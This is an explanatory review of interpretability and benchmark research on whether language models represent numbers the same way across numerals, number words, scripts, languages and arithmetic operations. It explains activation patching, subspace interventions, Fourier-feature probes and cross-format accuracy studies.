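# Whether language models use one representation of number across numerals, number words, languages and arithmetic operations

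## The question and the methods used to test it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the text that follows, one piece at a time. The same sum can be written as "7 + 2", "seven plus two" or, in Spanish, "siete más dos". The model receives "7", "seven" and "siete" as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn any link between them during training. The question is whether a trained model has one internal representation of seven, which all three forms lead to and which addition, subtraction and multiplication all use, or several representations that mostly happen to give the same answers.

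In this report, a *numeral* is a number written in digits, such as "7", and a *number word* is a number written in words, in any language, such as "seven" or "siete". The *format* of a problem is the form it is presented in, such as numerals, English number words, Python code, a word problem or a picture of the problem. *Operands* are the numbers that go into a calculation, and the *result* is the number that comes out.

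Test scores alone cannot settle the question. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* that many internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A model with a single representation of seven could still fail on "siete más dos" because it handles "más" badly, and a model with a separate representation for each format could answer correctly in every format. Most of the evidence therefore comes from *activations*, the intermediate values that a model computes between its input and its output.

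### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model receives text as *tokens*, chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. How many tokens a number takes depends on the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999 (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*). *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studies Google's Gemma 4 12B, which splits numbers into digits, so "52" is a 5 followed by a 2. A longer number word, such as "forty-four", usually takes several tokens. Researchers who want to edit a number's representation inside a model therefore have to choose at which token to edit it.

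The model turns each token into a vector (3,840 values long in Gemma 4 12B) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in that model). Each layer has two parts. *Attention heads* copy information from one token position to another. The *MLP*, short for multilayer perceptron, works at each position separately and consists of thousands of *neurons*. A neuron computes one value, its activation, and contributes a fixed vector of its own multiplied by that value. Both parts add their output to whatever vector is already at the position:

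new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token. Given "7 + 2 =", the model makes this prediction at the equals sign, so information about the 7 and the 2 has to move there from earlier positions before the model can output "9".

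Layers read from the residual stream and write to it by linear maps, so a quantity need not sit in one particular entry of the vector. It can lie along a *direction*, a weighted mixture of many entries, and one vector can hold several quantities along different directions. A set of such directions spans a *subspace*. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, without changing the model's behavior. It therefore makes sense to ask which directions, rather than which entry, hold the number seven, and whether they are the same directions for "7" and for "seven".

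### Four things that "shared" can mean

Claims that two formats "share a representation" run together at least four different situations.

In the loosest sense, the formats share components, meaning that the same neurons or attention heads matter for both. Those components may still do different things for each format, since the same neuron can be active for "7 + 2" and for "seven plus two" while responding to a different property of each. De Varda and colleagues state this limit explicitly. Their method can measure whether two formats engage the same units, but they do not infer from this which computation those units support.

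A stronger claim is that the formats share directions, meaning that "7" and "seven" move the residual stream along the same line and by a similar amount. A later layer that detects a seven in one format would then detect it in the other without translation. Formats can share a direction without sharing components, because two different neurons can write along the same direction. They can also share a neuron without meeting the stronger claim, because that neuron can write along its direction at different strengths in the two formats.

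Formats can also share geometry without sharing directions. As a simplified example, suppose a model stores the number n at the point (n, 0) when it is written as a numeral and at (0, n) when it is written as a word. The distance between any two numbers is the same in both formats; 3 and 5, for instance, are 2 apart. But a layer that uses only the first coordinate gets the right value for every numeral and zero for every number word. A 90-degree rotation converts one code into the other. Common measures of similarity between activations compare patterns of distances or angles, which rotation doesn't change. Juan and colleagues explain that these measures therefore give the same score to identical directions and to rotated ones.

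Finally, two activations can look alike only because the model is about to output the same token. "6 + 3 =" and "12 − 3 =" both lead to "9", so at the equals sign, both runs have to raise the logit of "9" in the late layers. This creates some similarity between their activations even if the model uses separate machinery for addition and subtraction. The effect is harder to notice in a model that writes digit by digit. The activations for 52 and 57, for example, may match because both numbers begin with 5 rather than because of their quantities. An experimenter can guard against this by examining activations at an operand before any answer exists, choosing formats whose answers use different tokens, or removing the directions that feed the digit logits and checking what similarity remains.

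### Activation patching

Looking at a model's activations shows what information they contain. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. The standard technique is *activation patching*, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, the *donor*, and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on a second prompt, the *base*, and replaces the activation at a chosen layer and token position with the donor's. The base run continues from the patched activation, and the experimenter compares its output with that of an unpatched base run. (Heimersheim and Nanda call the two prompts source and destination; other papers call the operation an interchange intervention.) The patch can replace the entire residual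 stream at one position, the output of one attention head, or the activation of a single neuron.

Kantamneni and Tegmark apply activation patching to addition. To test the activation at an operand's token, they run the model on a′ + b, replace the activation at a′ with the activation at a from a run on a + b, and measure how much the logit of the answer to a + b rises. For example, if they patch the activation at "7" from 7 + 4 into the position of "5" in 5 + 4, they measure the rise in the logit of "11".

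A patch traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Patching from a donor prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian locates the parts that deal with the language. Experiments across formats usually change both the numbers and the wording, as when the donor is "seven plus three equals" and the original prompt is "5 + 4 =". Patching the whole residual stream then transfers both differences. A donor with the same numbers in the other format, "five plus four equals", is a useful control because any change it produces must come from the format.

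A patch can also fail when the model does use the patched activation. If the model holds two copies of an operand and either is enough, replacing one may have no effect. If the answer depends on two activations jointly, supplying only one from the donor may also have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR gates and AND gates. They recommend choosing the direction of the patch accordingly, because restoring a behaviour tests whether an activation is sufficient for it, while breaking the behaviour tests whether the activation is necessary.

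### Swapping a subspace instead of the whole vector

A more selective edit moves only the number and leaves the rest of the base's activation alone. For that, one has to know which directions hold the number. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, finds them by optimisation. In the notation of Juan and colleagues the edit is

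h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_b)

Here h_b is the base run's residual stream vector at the chosen layer and position, and h_d is the donor's vector at its corresponding position. The k columns of the matrix R are the directions under test. They have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so RᵀR = I. Multiplying a vector by Rᵀ gives its coordinates along those directions, so Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_b is the difference between donor and base in those coordinates only. Multiplying that difference by R gives a vector with as many entries as h_b, and adding it to h_b gives the edited vector h′. The base run then continues with h′ in place of h_b.

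In a small example, the vectors have three entries and R is the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The base is (5, 0, 2) and the donor is (5, 5, 9). The base's coordinate along R is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and the donor's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The difference is 4, so the edit adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the base and produces (7.4, 3.2, 2). The edited vector's coordinate along R is now 7, the same as the donor's. Its third entry is still the base's 2 because R has no component there. In real experiments, the number of directions k is far smaller than the number of entries in the vector; Juan and colleagues use 22 directions out of 3,840.

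To learn R, the experimenter chooses a layer, a token position and k, and states a hypothesis such as "these directions hold the first operand". The hypothesis implies an answer for every pair of base and donor. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the model's weights fixed, so that swapping coordinates along R's columns produces the predicted answers as often as possible. If the search succeeds, the columns of R span a *causal subspace* for the variable in the hypothesis.

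The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If 150 of 200 swaps do so, the IIA is 75%. The score depends on the hypothesis being tested, so the same 200 outputs could score 75% for "first operand" and close to zero for "result". Definitions of a correct output vary a little. Juan and colleagues count a swap as successful only if the model writes all the digits of the number. A learned subspace, unlike a patch of the whole vector, also depends on the choice of training objective, and this choice can inflate the effect, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

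Experimenters can reuse a subspace learned in one format to distinguish shared directions from shared geometry. In *direct reuse*, they apply the R learned on one condition unchanged to another, with base and donor both from the new condition. This works to the extent that the directions coincide. In *aligned reuse*, they first fit a map between the two conditions, such as a rotation and a rescaling. In the two-dimensional example above, the numeral direction would have no effect on number words if reused directly, but would work perfectly after a quarter turn.

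### Moving an operand and moving a result

Suppose the base is "5 + 4 =", with the answer 9, and the donor is "seven plus three equals", with the answer ten. The experimenter patches something from the donor into the base, and the model writes a number. The candidates are all different:

| Output after the patch | What the patch changed |
|---|---|
| 11 | The first operand moved: the base computed 7 + 4 |
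| 8 | The second operand moved: the base computed 5 + 3 |
| 10 | The donor's result moved and replaced the base's own |
| 9 | Nothing that affects the answer |

The numbers must be chosen so that different explanations predict different outputs. If the donor were instead "seven plus four equals", an output of 11 could mean that either the seven or the finished sum had been transferred. With the original donor, an output of "ten" in letters would show that the donor's format had been transferred along with its result.

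An output of 11 is stronger evidence of a shared representation than an output of 10. Neither prompt has 11 as its answer, so to produce it the base run has to add a seven that entered the model as an English word to a 4 that entered as a digit. Whatever does the adding for numerals must therefore be able to use the number word's representation of seven, at least at that layer and position. An output of 10 shows only that the last stages of the base run can write out a finished ten from elsewhere, because the donor may have done its addition by an entirely separate route. Results are also represented close to the output, where two activations may match only because they lead to the same token.

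The output can also be 10 if the patch moves both of the donor's operands rather than its result, because the base then computes 7 + 3. Geiger and colleagues met the same problem in a task about word meanings. They found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, but when they decomposed it, they found the identities of the two words. To rule this out in arithmetic, an experimenter can look for smaller subspaces that move each operand separately, or patch at a point where the operands no longer influence the answer.

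Published experiments differ in which number they intervene on. Kantamneni and Tegmark patch an operand at its own token, while Juan and colleagues swap the result at the last token before the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) learn separate subspaces for each of the two inputs and the output, in ordinary sums and in problems about months, weekdays and hours. Even if an operand swap and a result swap had the same IIA score, they would not be equally strong evidence for a shared number code.

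### Fourier features

Several of these experiments rely on a specific proposal about how a model might lay numbers out in its residual stream. For a chosen period T, the *Fourier features* of a number n are the pair

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

which together place n on a circle that it goes round once every T steps. With T = 10 each step is 36 degrees. The number 4 lands at 144 degrees. The number 14 lands at 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144, so it has the same phase and the same two feature values, about −0.81 and 0.59. A circle of period 10 records the units digit and discards everything else. With T = 2 the circle has only two occupied points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

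A single circle of period 10 would put 4 and 14 at the same point, so the proposal uses several circles. On a circle of period 100, the two numbers are at 14.4 and 50.4 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark combine circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a linear term that grows with n, which makes nine values per number. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied the term "Fourier features" to numbers in pretrained language models, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They distinguish long periods, which give a number's approximate size, from short ones, which give its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

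Such a code suits addition because adding a fixed amount amounts to a rotation. On the circle of period 10, adding 3 is a rotation of 108 degrees, which takes 4 from 144 to 252 degrees, the position of 7. The circle also illustrates the difference between shared directions and shared geometry. "4" and "four" share directions if they fall at the same angle on the same circle in the residual stream, but only geometry if the number words form a circle in a different plane with the same order.

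### Attribution patching and Jaccard overlap

To compare components across formats, researchers first need to know which components matter in each. Patching every neuron one at a time is slow, since each patch requires another run of the model and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents as a way to do this at scale, estimates all the effects at once:

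estimated effect = (donor activation − base activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which some measure of the output, such as the logit of "11" minus the logit of "9", changes with the activation in the base run. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass give every term needed for every component in the model.

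The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, which it may not be. For example, if the output measure were the square of an activation and the activation went from 1 to 3, the true change would be 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so the estimate would be 2 × 2 = 4. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses errors of this kind. One remedy is to use the estimate only to make a shortlist. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) takes the 2,000 highest-scoring neurons in each layer and ranks them again by exact activation patching.

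These papers call the components at the top of such a ranking a *circuit* for the task. As with any patch, what the circuit contains depends on the choice of prompts. De Varda and colleagues take the top 1% of MLP neurons, and they pair each problem with a version that swaps plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. Their ranking therefore picks out neurons that matter for the difference between adding and subtracting. These may not be the neurons that distinguish 44 from 45.

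*Jaccard overlap* then compares two circuits. It is the number of components that both contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 neurons with 20 in common cover 180 different neurons, so their overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11. Whether that is small depends on the overlap expected by chance, which is about 0.005 for two random selections of 1% of a model's neurons.

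Studies differ in the kind of item they count when measuring overlap. Naganna and colleagues compute a three-way overlap, the neurons common to the circuits for symbols, Python code and word problems as a share of all the neurons in any of the three. Adding a format cannot raise this share. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, use the same formula, which they call intersection over union, to compare prompts such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but they count connections between components. An overlap of 0.2 between sets of connections is therefore not on the same scale as an overlap of 0.2 between sets of neurons.

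## Accuracy with number words, other scripts and other languages

The simplest way to compare formats is to give a model the same calculations with the numbers written differently and count the correct answers. Across 13 models, de Varda and colleagues found a median accuracy of 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% with English number words, 17.9% with Spanish ones and 6.8% with Italian ones. It is hard to tell why accuracy falls, because a model answering "siete más dos" has to read the words, do the sum and write the answer, and a mistake at any of these steps can make the answer wrong.

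### The arithmetic inside number words

Reading a number word takes some arithmetic. English has a small set of simple number words and a grammar for combining them. In two examples from *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), "twenty-three" is 2 × 10 + 3 and "three hundred and five" is 3 × 100 + 5. Numerals also combine parts, but they use one rule, in which a digit's position gives the power of ten that multiplies it. The rule for number words depends on the language and sometimes on the number.

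German number words put units before tens. Rubehn, Rzymski and colleagues (2025) break the German word for 21 into "one and twenty" in *Annotating and Inferring Compositional Structures in Numeral Systems Across Languages*, a comparison of 25 languages. Hundreds come first, so 234 is *zweihundertvierunddreißig* ("two hundred four and thirty"), with its digits in the order 2, 4, 3.

The French word for 97 is *quatre-vingt-dix-sept*, literally "four-twenty-ten-seven", or 4 × 20 + 10 + 7. Someone reading from left to right has 4 after the first part, 80 after the second, 90 after the third and 97 only at the end. The word doesn't show that the first two parts are multiplied and the others added. Language models of this kind compute the vector at each token from that token and earlier ones. The vector at "quatre" therefore cannot hold 97, and an experimenter has to look for the whole number at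 the end of the word.

Other languages form some number words by subtraction or use a base other than ten. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) gives four ways of building 29: 20 + 9 in French, 30 − 1 in Bengali, 2 × 10 + (10 − 1) in Tamil and 2 × 12 + 5 in Birom, a language of Nigeria. Tokenization may make such words even harder for models, because tokenizers don't necessarily split words between their meaningful parts.

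Complicated number words do not always mean low scores. *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2020) tested the guess that an earlier generation of models would do best in Japanese, which has transparent number words, and worst in French, but the ranking of the languages changed from task to task. Number words are not always harder than numerals either. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compared the two in embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, and most did slightly better with "twenty-four" than with "24". This may be partly because these models do not have to write an answer.

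### Changing the digits and the punctuation

In *1,729 vs. १७२९* (the second number is 1,729 in Devanagari, the script of Hindi), Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) mostly tested numerals written in different scripts. They rewrote each of 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, with operands of one to eight digits, in 20 scripts. They tested nine models but focused their analysis on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025, because the other five, which were small, did so badly. When the instructions and the word for the operation stayed in English, switching from the usual digits to another script cut average accuracy by about 66–87%.

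Reddy and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each script lowered the odds of a correct answer, holding constant the operation, the length of the operands and the number of tokens per digit. They left out Gemini, because its scores were too low, and five scripts on which the models often scored zero. Among the other 15 scripts, Persian digits lowered the odds the least, by a factor of about 3.6. Chinese lowered them the most, by a factor of about 35, followed by Tamil at about 30.

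The other scripts replace each digit with one symbol, but the Chinese problems spell the numbers out. One operand is 三百八十二万六千九百九十五, which reads "three hundred, eight tens, two" times ten thousand, then "six thousand, nine hundred, nine tens, five", or 382 × 10,000 + 6,995 = 3,826,995. By the previous section's distinction, this is a number word. So in this study of scripts, accuracy falls most on the form that takes arithmetic to read, though a single language cannot show that the arithmetic is the reason. *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2021) links many machine translation errors to unit words like 万 (ten thousand), because a system translating into English has to recalculate the amount in thousands.

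Reddy and colleagues also tested reading separately, by asking the models to convert 30 numbers from each script into ordinary digits. On average, Claude converted 92% correctly, GPT-4o and Gemini 89%, and Llama 77%. The results for N'Ko, a West African script, show most clearly that models can fail at arithmetic even when they recognise the digits. Three of the four models converted every N'Ko number correctly and Gemini converted 97%, but N'Ko is one of the five scripts left out of the regression because arithmetic scores were so often zero.

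Difficulty writing the answer might explain the drop in accuracy. The arithmetic prompts told the models to answer in the same script as the question, but the conversion test covered only conversion into ordinary digits. A model could read two N'Ko numbers, add them correctly using the same representation it uses for "7" and "2", and still score zero because it cannot write the sum in N'Ko. The 66–87% drop therefore combines at least two kinds of failure, only one of which concerns how the model represents quantity while it calculates.

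Language models can make mistakes when writing a number in words, even when no calculation is needed. In *Tigrinya Number Verbalization*, Gaim and Tesfamariam (2026) asked six models to write out 100 numbers, dates, times and prices in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Claude Opus 4.5 got 65% right, Gemini 3 Flash 44% and GPT-5.2 17%. Tigrinya attaches a suffix meaning "and" to each part of 25 but not to the parts of 15, and the models often omitted or misplaced this suffix. In an arithmetic test in Tigrinya, these errors would be counted as wrong answers.

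*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports that rewriting the numbers in small models' step-by-step reasoning as English words lowered accuracy by only 2.4%. The errors were concentrated on problems where the final answer had been spelled out. The reasoning already contained the result, so the test mostly measures how well the models copy it out.

Several changes to the prompt restored some of the accuracy lost with other scripts. Naming the script made no noticeable difference. Translating the words for the operation, such as "divided by", into a language that uses the same script as the digits helped substantially. Adding a list that matched each foreign digit to its ordinary equivalent helped most. In the regression, adding the list multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8. This is well short of offsetting the effect of even the script that reduced accuracy least, although the figure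 is an average over scripts and models that differ a great deal. The list could help with reading the digits, writing them or both, so this result doesn't show where the failure occurs either.

In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept the ordinary digits and changed only the punctuation. Models did about as well with the American and British style (922,436.38) as with plain digits, or better. They did worst with the style common in continental Europe and Latin America (922.436,38), which swaps the two marks and lowered the odds of a correct answer by a factor of almost ten. Some of these errors may be misreadings. In one sample problem, the second operand is "4.359", which means 4,359 in the European style but a little over four in the American one.

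This experiment did vary the answer's format separately. In one condition the models could use any punctuation, and in another they had to copy the question's style. That requirement alone roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. A hint explaining the marks did little, but two worked examples raised accuracy by 20–60%. Since the examples taught the models no arithmetic, much of the earlier loss must have come from handling the notation.

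### Puzzles about unfamiliar number systems

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether models can work out the arithmetic inside number words they have never seen. They took ten puzzles from linguistics olympiads, contests in which school students deduce the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Each puzzle used a different language, with numbers in base 5, 6, 8, 20 or 24. The main models were OpenAI's o1-mini and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1. Both write out their reasoning before they answer.

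To prevent the models from recalling the languages, the researchers replaced every meaningful part of a word with a letter or an invented word. One line of the puzzle about Drehu, a language of New Caledonia, became

masaad pagig nge masaad opbob = 31

Drehu counts in twenties. The line means (1 × 20) + 1 + 10, with "masaad" for one, "pagig" for twenty and "opbob" for ten. A solver has to work out the value of each word, and also that the first two values are multiplied and the rest are added.

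The researchers then made the operations visible, as if one wrote "twenty + three" for "twenty-three". The same line turned into

(masaad × pagig) + masaad + opbob = 31

In two further versions they marked the operations with unfamiliar signs, either Greek letters or invented words such as "xebrut". They ran each puzzle five times per version.

When the operations were marked with the familiar + and ×, o1-mini scored at or near the maximum, and the DeepSeek model also improved significantly. Unfamiliar signs gave no reliable improvement. When the number words were invented, o1-mini did worse with the operations marked by more invented words than with them left unmarked, presumably because it then had to work out which words were numbers and which were operations. The models could therefore find the unknown values once the structure was given, but they often could not infer that structure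 from the examples or recognise an operation behind an unfamiliar sign.

Extra information helped o1-mini when the operations were hidden. Naming the language helped more than explaining, with the example "twenty-nine = 20 + 9", that number words can contain unstated addition or multiplication. The name probably let the model use what it already knew about the language, which is a different skill from inferring a rule.

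To test whether any single feature of the number systems explained the failures, the researchers built simple puzzles that varied one feature at a time. For example, given AB = 51, AC = 57 and DB = 41, a solver has to find DC, which is 47. Other versions reversed the order of the parts, built 27 as 30 − 3 instead of 20 + 7, or changed the base. GPT-4 solved nearly all of these puzzles, and o1-mini solved all of them, including every base tested between 4 and 19. The failures occurred when a puzzle combined several features and left the operations unmarked.

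The experiment used only ten puzzles, and scores varied a lot between languages. It also has limited relevance to familiar number words. "Twenty-three" appears often in training data, so a model may have learned its value directly, much as English speakers know "eleven" without analysing it. A model that fails to decode "masaad pagig" could still have the same internal representation for "twenty-three" and "23".

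### Models from 2026

Some of these failures are out of date. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six number systems, gave Claude models a few dozen examples from each, and had them write 500 other numbers below a million in words. One system was regular, and the others had complications found in real languages. For example, 22 is *keifti sei* in the system modelled on English and *sei pa keifti* in the one with German word order. Two systems followed a pattern found in Igbo, where 1,000 is "one thousand" but 2,000 is "thousand two".

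Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, failed badly on three of the six systems when it had to reason out the rules, and it got almost no numbers completely right when it had to write a program for them. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors on four systems and a few on the two Igbo-like ones. Li and Sproat traced those errors to a bug in their own answer key. They had intended "thousand" to move to the end only when the multiplier was the number one, but the key moved it for any multiplier that began with the digit 1, such as 163, while Opus followed the more natural rule.

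Models have also improved at inferring hidden rules outside number systems from a few examples. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published. The contest's jury awarded 79.5 points to Opus 4.8, above the 70 needed for a gold medal. None of the five problems was about numbers, and neither study repeats the experiment with marked and unmarked operations. Still, Bhattacharya and colleagues' conclusion that current reasoning models fail at such inference should be read as a finding about o1-mini and its contemporaries.

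High scores on these newer tests are weak evidence of a shared number code. Li and Sproat gave the model digits and asked for words, which required no calculation, and in the programming condition the program did the conversion. In an arithmetic test, a model that reasons in writing can rewrite "siete más dos" as "7 + 2", add the digits and translate the 9 back into "nueve", even if it represents "siete" and "7" differently when it first reads them.

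## Similarity and probing: whether "7" and "seven" have similar activations

If a model has one representation of seven, its activations for "7" should resemble its activations for "seven". Some researchers measure this similarity directly. Others fit a *probe*, a small function that predicts a number from an activation, and check how often its predictions are right.

### Comparing numerals with English

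In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in its middle layers, whether they are in English, Chinese, code or numerals. For arithmetic, they took 1,123 expressions such as "5+3" and "5*3", with a second operand from 1 to 9 and a result below 100. They translated each into English ("five plus three") and compared every numeral expression with every English one by *cosine similarity*. This is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

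Exact translations, such as "5+3" and "five plus three", were highly similar, but Wu and colleagues caution that this is to be expected. A model's starting vectors for "5" and "five", their *embeddings*, are already close, so adding up the token embeddings in each expression would make the two expressions similar. The researchers found it more interesting that expressions with different numbers but the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", were more similar than expressions with different values.

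Embeddings could explain part of this second result too. Because the second operand never exceeds 9, additions with the same value also have similar first operands. The additions that make 52, for example, run from 43+9 to 51+1. "51+1" and "fifty plus two" therefore contain numbers close to each other, unlike a typical pair with different values, such as "51+1" and "twelve plus three". The same-value group also includes pairs like "5+3" and "three plus five", which differ only in notation and word order. The arithmetic experiment has no control for shared words like the one in Wu and colleagues' sentence experiment, which swapped two names to change the meaning but not the words.

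Wu and colleagues also examined a number that the model is about to output. After "8=5+", the next token should be "3". The *logit lens* converts an activation from an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if the activation came from the last layer. In Llama-3, "3" and "three" had similar probabilities until around layer 25 of 32, and then "3" became more likely. They also plotted the activations along the directions that best separate the output vectors of ten numerals and ten English number words. In the intermediate layers, the activations passed through the region of the English words, even though the model was about to output a digit.

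A plot like this leaves out almost all of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and the logit lens gives a more modest result, with the English word only about as likely as the numeral. When the same model read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was clearly more likely than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. The evidence that Llama-3 uses English as an intermediate step is therefore weaker for arithmetic than for Chinese.

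### Steering a numeral problem with English

Wu and colleagues also intervened on 846 additions such as "4=1+3". At the plus sign, they added a vector meant to make the model write 2 instead of 3. They computed this vector from English text, as the difference between the activation at the end of a prefix that must continue with "three", such as "Eight equals to five plus", and the activation at the end of one that must continue with "two". They counted a success only if the model wrote the smaller number and then made up the difference, as in "4=1+2+1". At the best intervention strength, the model did this in over 90% of cases.

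This is better evidence than similarity alone, because a direction found in English changed the output of a numeral problem without any map between the two formats. But the direction represents a number the model is about to write, and the intervention came late, at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2, so the result doesn't show that the model encodes the operands "7" and "seven" in the same way. Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that the intervention changed the model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that once the model has written the 2, it can continue from the text "4=1+2" as it would from any other prompt.

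### From linear probes to waves

Early probes treated a number's value as a position along a single direction. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with operands of two to ten digits and fitted a linear probe for the logarithm of each operand. The probe's predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them. A model could use a representation this imprecise to judge a number's size, but not to add exactly.

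Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' arithmetic mistakes. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831, even though 831 is closer to the correct value. They therefore fitted a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps an activation to a point on a circle of period 10, and the angle gives the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below about 20%.

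Levy and Geva's probe that put the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions succeeded less than 1% of the time, and they concluded that the models represent individual digits and not the value as a whole. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even slight noise gives the wrong number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, instead used a probe with many waves of different periods. It recovered whole numbers from input embeddings with very high accuracy, and did better than a linear probe like that of Zhu and colleagues.

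Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, improved this probe and applied it to the activations inside the models. The probe first reduces the activation to a list of features zⱼ, usually 100 of them, each a weighted sum of the activation's entries. It then gives every candidate number n from 0 to 999 a score:

score(n) = Σⱼ zⱼ aⱼ sin(fⱼn + φⱼ)

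Each feature has its own wave. Training sets the wave's height aⱼ, frequency fⱼ and starting point φⱼ, along with the weights that produce zⱼ. The probe predicts the candidate with the highest score.

In a simplified example, the probe uses two waves of period 10, sin(2πn/10) and cos(2πn/10), and the activation's two features are the values of these waves at 4. The score for n is then cos(2π(n − 4)/10), which is highest at 4, 14, 24 and so on. Waves with longer periods distinguish these numbers from one another. Because each wave has a value at every number, the probe can score numbers that were absent from its training data, and Štefánik and colleagues tested it only on such numbers.

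Štefánik and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases and above 80% in almost all, and most of the weak results were in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one layer of the smallest Llama model also worked well on the other layers, except for the first and last. When probes were trained on all layers but one and tested on the omitted layer, accuracy was close to 100% for most intermediate layers. The researchers attribute this consistency mainly to the residual stream, which carries the contents of earlier layers forward.

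Probes trained on ordinary text, such as recipes, medical codes and word problems, also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text. The arithmetic-trained probes had presumably learned features of the prompt along with the number, so a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the model represents numbers differently in the new context.

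### Testing the probes on number words

Despite its title, the study by Štefánik and colleagues includes little about number words. They fitted new probes to the words "one" to "ten", training on nine words and testing on the tenth. These probes got five to eight of the ten words right, depending on the model, compared with three or four for the earlier probe with fixed waves. This suggests that number words are also arranged in a partly wave-like way. But each probe was trained only on words, so the result doesn't show whether the models represent "seven" along the same directions as "7".

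Levy and Geva ran that test in an appendix, where they applied the digit probes they had trained on numerals, unchanged, to the words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6% in layer 14. If number words formed the same circles as numerals but in unrelated directions, accuracy would be close to chance. So the two formats appear to share some directions in the middle of the model.

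The result is also hard to explain by similar embeddings alone. Levy and Geva read the activation at the last token, which for "twenty-two" comes after "twenty", so information about the tens digit has to reach that position from an earlier token. But they tested only 51 words in one model, and the 68.6% comes from the best layer. The errors may occur because the model represents some number words differently, or because it hasn't finished combining their parts.

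### Why different models arrive at similar codes

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why many models have wave-like number codes. They measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 repeat at each period. Every system had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, including older word embeddings that involve no language model. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, probably because people write round numbers more often.

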